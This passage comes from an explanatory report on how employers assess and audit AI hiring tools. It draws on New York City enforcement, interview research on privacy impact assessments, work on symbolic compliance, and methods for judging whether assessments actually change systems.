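Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, that the department has a new research and analytics division, and that Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. In October 2026 The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described a city AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May would create an office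 within the department to handle complaints about AI.

These steps make the city more likely to find missing or poor audits, but they don't show that it has fined any employer for one. Much of the commentary predicting stricter enforcement comes from firms that would benefit from it. WilmerHale and DLA Piper advise companies on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt's consultancy offers bias audits.

### Who does the work?

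An employer has to know which AI tools it uses before it can decide which rules apply. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) advises employers to map every point where AI influences an employment decision and to record the responsible person, the vendor and the process. It recommends including AI features inside broader software, which a recruiter might switch on without thinking of them as a new AI tool. This is advice from two lawyers, so it doesn't show how many employers keep such an inventory.

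The employer with 10,000 applications might divide the work as follows.

| Task | Who does it | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the inventory | Compliance team | Recruiters who report new tools and new uses |
| Complete the assessment | Head of recruitment | Test results and data sources from the provider |
| Check the assessment | Privacy officer and lawyers | Access to the evidence behind the answers |
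| Negotiate the contract | Purchasing department | A list of the information the assessors will need |
| Accept the remaining risk or stop the project | Senior manager | An honest account of unresolved problems |

The head of recruitment knows how staff use the score but may also want the tool approved. The privacy officer has less stake in its approval but may not know that recruiters have started using the score for a second job. If only one of them completes the form, it will lack something the other knows.

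The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, studied how more than 60 companies assess AI. Its *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2024) describes four common steps: deciding whether to start an assessment, gathering information about the model and system, weighing risks and benefits, and choosing and testing safeguards. The companies struggled to get information from developers and vendors, to anticipate the relevant risks, and to judge whether they had reduced those risks enough.

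Responsibility can remain unclear after a tool is in use. In 2024 the OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about software that takes over some of a manager's tasks, such as assigning or monitoring work. The managers often said the tools improved their decisions, but their concerns included unclear accountability and difficulty following the tools' logic. The survey recorded managers' opinions, so some firms may have assigned responsibility without telling them.

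Differences between state and city rules add to the work. Cunningham and Witt explain that Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell employees when they use AI in certain decisions, although the state has postponed the detailed rules. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027 that name the tool, its purpose, and the kinds and sources of personal data it uses. Neither state requires a yearly audit like New York City's. An employer that hires in all three places needs one reliable record of each tool, from which its staff can prepare the documents each place requires.

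### What happens after years of compulsory assessments?

Privacy assessments have a longer record than AI assessments, because the GDPR has required them for high-risk uses of personal data since 2018. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 professionals in 17 countries who conduct, check or advise on these assessments. The interviews took place in early 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The table shows some of the practices the interviewees described.

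| Practice | Participants |
|---|---|
| Developed their own assessment method | 14 of 26 |
| Kept assessments separate from wider processes such as project management | 12 of 26 |
| Had no explicit criteria for whether an assessment was good enough | 12 of 26 |
| Rarely or never involved the people whose data the project used | 11 of the 21 who discussed it |
| Did not publish their assessments | 10 of the 21 who discussed it |

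Researchers have published and evaluated many methods, but most of these professionals built their own or adapted guidance from regulators. They most often mentioned using the French data protection authority's free method and software, followed by Excel spreadsheets. An in-house method may suit an organisation better than a standard one, but it makes the organisation's assessments harder to compare with others'. European data protection authorities have since introduced a common template.

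A template ensures that staff answer every question, but not that they answer correctly. One participant said that it is very hard to judge the accuracy of the answers without testing. Another warned about the short questionnaires used to decide whether a project needs a full assessment. Staff asked whether a project uses personal data can answer "no" because they don't realise that some of their information counts. The participant recommended asking about specific items, such as names and biometric data. The employer could likewise ask "Does the software rank, score or filter applicants?" instead of "Does this project use high-risk AI?"

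#### Late, and then forgotten

Five participants said that organisations mostly carry out assessments as an afterthought. By then, it is harder to change the software or the contract.

Six participants said nobody reviews assessments after they are completed. Participants who named an interval most often suggested a year. One consultant thought every four or five months would be better, but found that clients considered the work finished and forgot about it. Others reassessed when something changed, such as a vendor or a technology.

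#### Whose risk?

Participants often complained that organisations assess risks to themselves, such as fines, more than risks to the people whose data they use. Of the 26 participants, 23 raised organisational and cultural problems like this one, including limited resources and managers who didn't see the value of the work. Half described difficulty assessing risks or getting safeguards put in place, and nine said that organisations see the assessments as a burden.

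Some participants left out the people affected because of cost or confidentiality, and one said clients saw no reason to include them. Six consulted employee councils. That makes sense for software that monitors staff, but an employee council doesn't represent the engineer whose application the hiring tool rejected. The employer would have to ask applicants or groups that represent people with foreign qualifications.

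Participants also saw benefits. Eleven mentioned compliance and governance, and eight said assessments made an organisation's activities and risks more visible. In a large organisation, senior managers may first learn from the form what a department does with people's data. Nine participants said assessments help to identify and reduce risks to the people affected.

These numbers reflect what some experienced professionals have seen and don't measure how common each problem is. Wairimu and colleagues recruited people through their own professional networks and recommendations, and nearly three-quarters of the participants worked in Europe. Privacy professionals may also overestimate the value of their work or blame colleagues for its failures.

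#### Getting answers from vendors

Participants said that large vendors sometimes offer their own assessments, which save customers time. Some are thorough, but one participant said vendors' assessments are often intentionally vague. Another pointed out that the AI Act makes the deployer responsible for assessing risks to fundamental rights even though a more powerful provider may be the only one able to reduce them.

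An adviser in the Netherlands strengthened customers' position by assessing a cloud provider's service on behalf of many organisations, identifying their shared risks and negotiating improvements. The agreements included audit rights, so independent auditors could check, for example, whether the provider deleted data on time. An employer with one small contract would struggle to win such terms alone, but a group of employers using the same hiring tool might succeed.

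#### Assessment fatigue

Only five participants said they had conducted a fundamental rights impact assessment, which Article 27 of the AI Act will require of some deployers. Several worried that the assessments would add paperwork to existing privacy and security reviews, and one called the result "assessment fatigue".

Suppose the employer has 12 AI tools and completes three ten-hour assessments for each, which takes 360 hours. If four of the ten hours are spent describing the same purpose, data and vendor, staff could write the description once and save eight hours per tool, or 96 hours overall. Eight participants discussed combining privacy and fundamental rights assessments. A combined form could treat each subject superficially or become too long for anyone to complete carefully. One participant estimated that a full version might run to 100 pages. Another suggested software that shows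 only the questions relevant to a particular project.

### Influence or symbolic compliance?

Supporters of mandatory assessments argue that the requirement creates experts and records dedicated to concerns such as privacy or fairness, and makes those concerns part of decisions. For example, a compliance officer who must approve a hiring tool can ask questions that a busy recruiter would not, and the written answers make it harder for a manager to claim later that nobody knew about a problem.

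The legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found some support for this in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008). They compared the US State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which both planned to put radio chips in travel documents. Although the same law required both to assess the effects on privacy, Homeland Security took the task more seriously. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed this partly to its privacy office, which had expert staff and a chief whose position Congress had created, and partly to outside scrutiny.

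The comparison covers only two departments, which differed in many other ways. Wairimu and colleagues note that Bamberger and Mulligan's later work on the subject, from 2012, used interviews with one chief privacy officer and three former employees at Homeland Security. The interviewees know how the office worked but also have reasons to think well of it.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman was more pessimistic about compliance with civil rights law. American laws banned workplace discrimination without specifying what employers had to do, so employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argues that judges came to treat these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. An employer could then satisfy a court with *symbolic compliance*, which looks like obeying the law but may change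 little for employees.

Cunningham and Witt report that Connecticut's courts will be able to consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. If judges ask only whether an employer tested its tool, a poor bias audit could help the employer as much as a good one. Employers would have a reason to test properly if judges also examined the method and results, as California's rules allow.

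DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, which generally lets a client keep legal advice confidential. Privilege may encourage employers to look for problems they would otherwise avoid discovering, but it also means that applicants and researchers may never learn what the lawyers found.

A large study of diversity programmes suggests that some compliance structures achieve much more than others. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined 708 private American workplaces over about three decades. Workplaces that made particular people responsible for diversity, through dedicated staff, committees or plans, saw the broadest increases in the share of managers who were women or Black. Diversity training had little effect on average. The researchers didn't assign these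 measures at random, and findings about promoting managers may not apply to controlling software. Still, the results count against the view that compliance offices are always symbolic, and they suggest that an employer should put someone in charge before adding more paperwork.

### What would tell the two apart?

An assessment has influence if it leads the organisation to do something it would not otherwise have done. Suppose the employer completes 40 assessments in a year, of which 30 lead to a reworded privacy notice, six to a new safeguard, three to a software change and one to a cancelled project. The employer could truthfully report that every assessment led to a change, although three-quarters changed only the wording of a notice. It would learn more by recording each type of change separately.

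| Evidence of influence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Changes to the system after an assessment | Developers might have made them anyway |
| Projects stopped or refused | A low number may mean that staff no longer propose risky projects |
| Promised safeguards that an auditor later finds in use | A safeguard can be in use and still not work |
| Fewer errors or smaller gaps between groups | The applicants or the software may have changed at the same time |

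A comparison would help with the first problem. If the employer has 24 older tools that no law requires it to assess by a certain date, it could choose 12 at random to assess now and leave the rest until next quarter. Suppose staff change seven of the assessed tools and two of the others in the meantime. If assessments made no difference, seven or more of the nine changed tools would be in the assessed group only about 4.5% of the time. Someone would still have to judge whether the seven changes were improvements.

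No study described here made such a comparison. Wairimu and colleagues' interview guide included a question about whether assessments had led to changes in the system, but their paper gives individual examples rather than the number of participants who said yes. One participant said they would stop a project if the whole project proved to be high-risk, and another blocked activities whose risks were too high. A third described restricting some uses of data and deleting other data, but also said projects could go ahead before all the safeguards were ready, with the organisation accepting the risk in the meantime.

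Assessors who recommend a safeguard may not know whether anyone introduced it. Of the 11 participants who discussed checking, six followed up themselves. One, an adviser who had negotiated audit rights, relied on independent auditors. The other four knew little or nothing about what happened next, or took no part in putting the safeguards in place.

Companies occasionally announce changes that follow internal reviews. When Microsoft published a new version of its internal AI standard in June 2022, it said it would stop offering general access to software that claimed to infer emotions from faces. It cited privacy concerns and scientific doubts about the technology. But companies choose which decisions to publicise, so such cases don't show how often companies overrule their reviewers' objections.

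Amsterdam's Smart Check has a more complete public record. During consultation, benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables from the system, but they could not persuade it to end the experiment. The city stopped only after the live pilot produced biased results.
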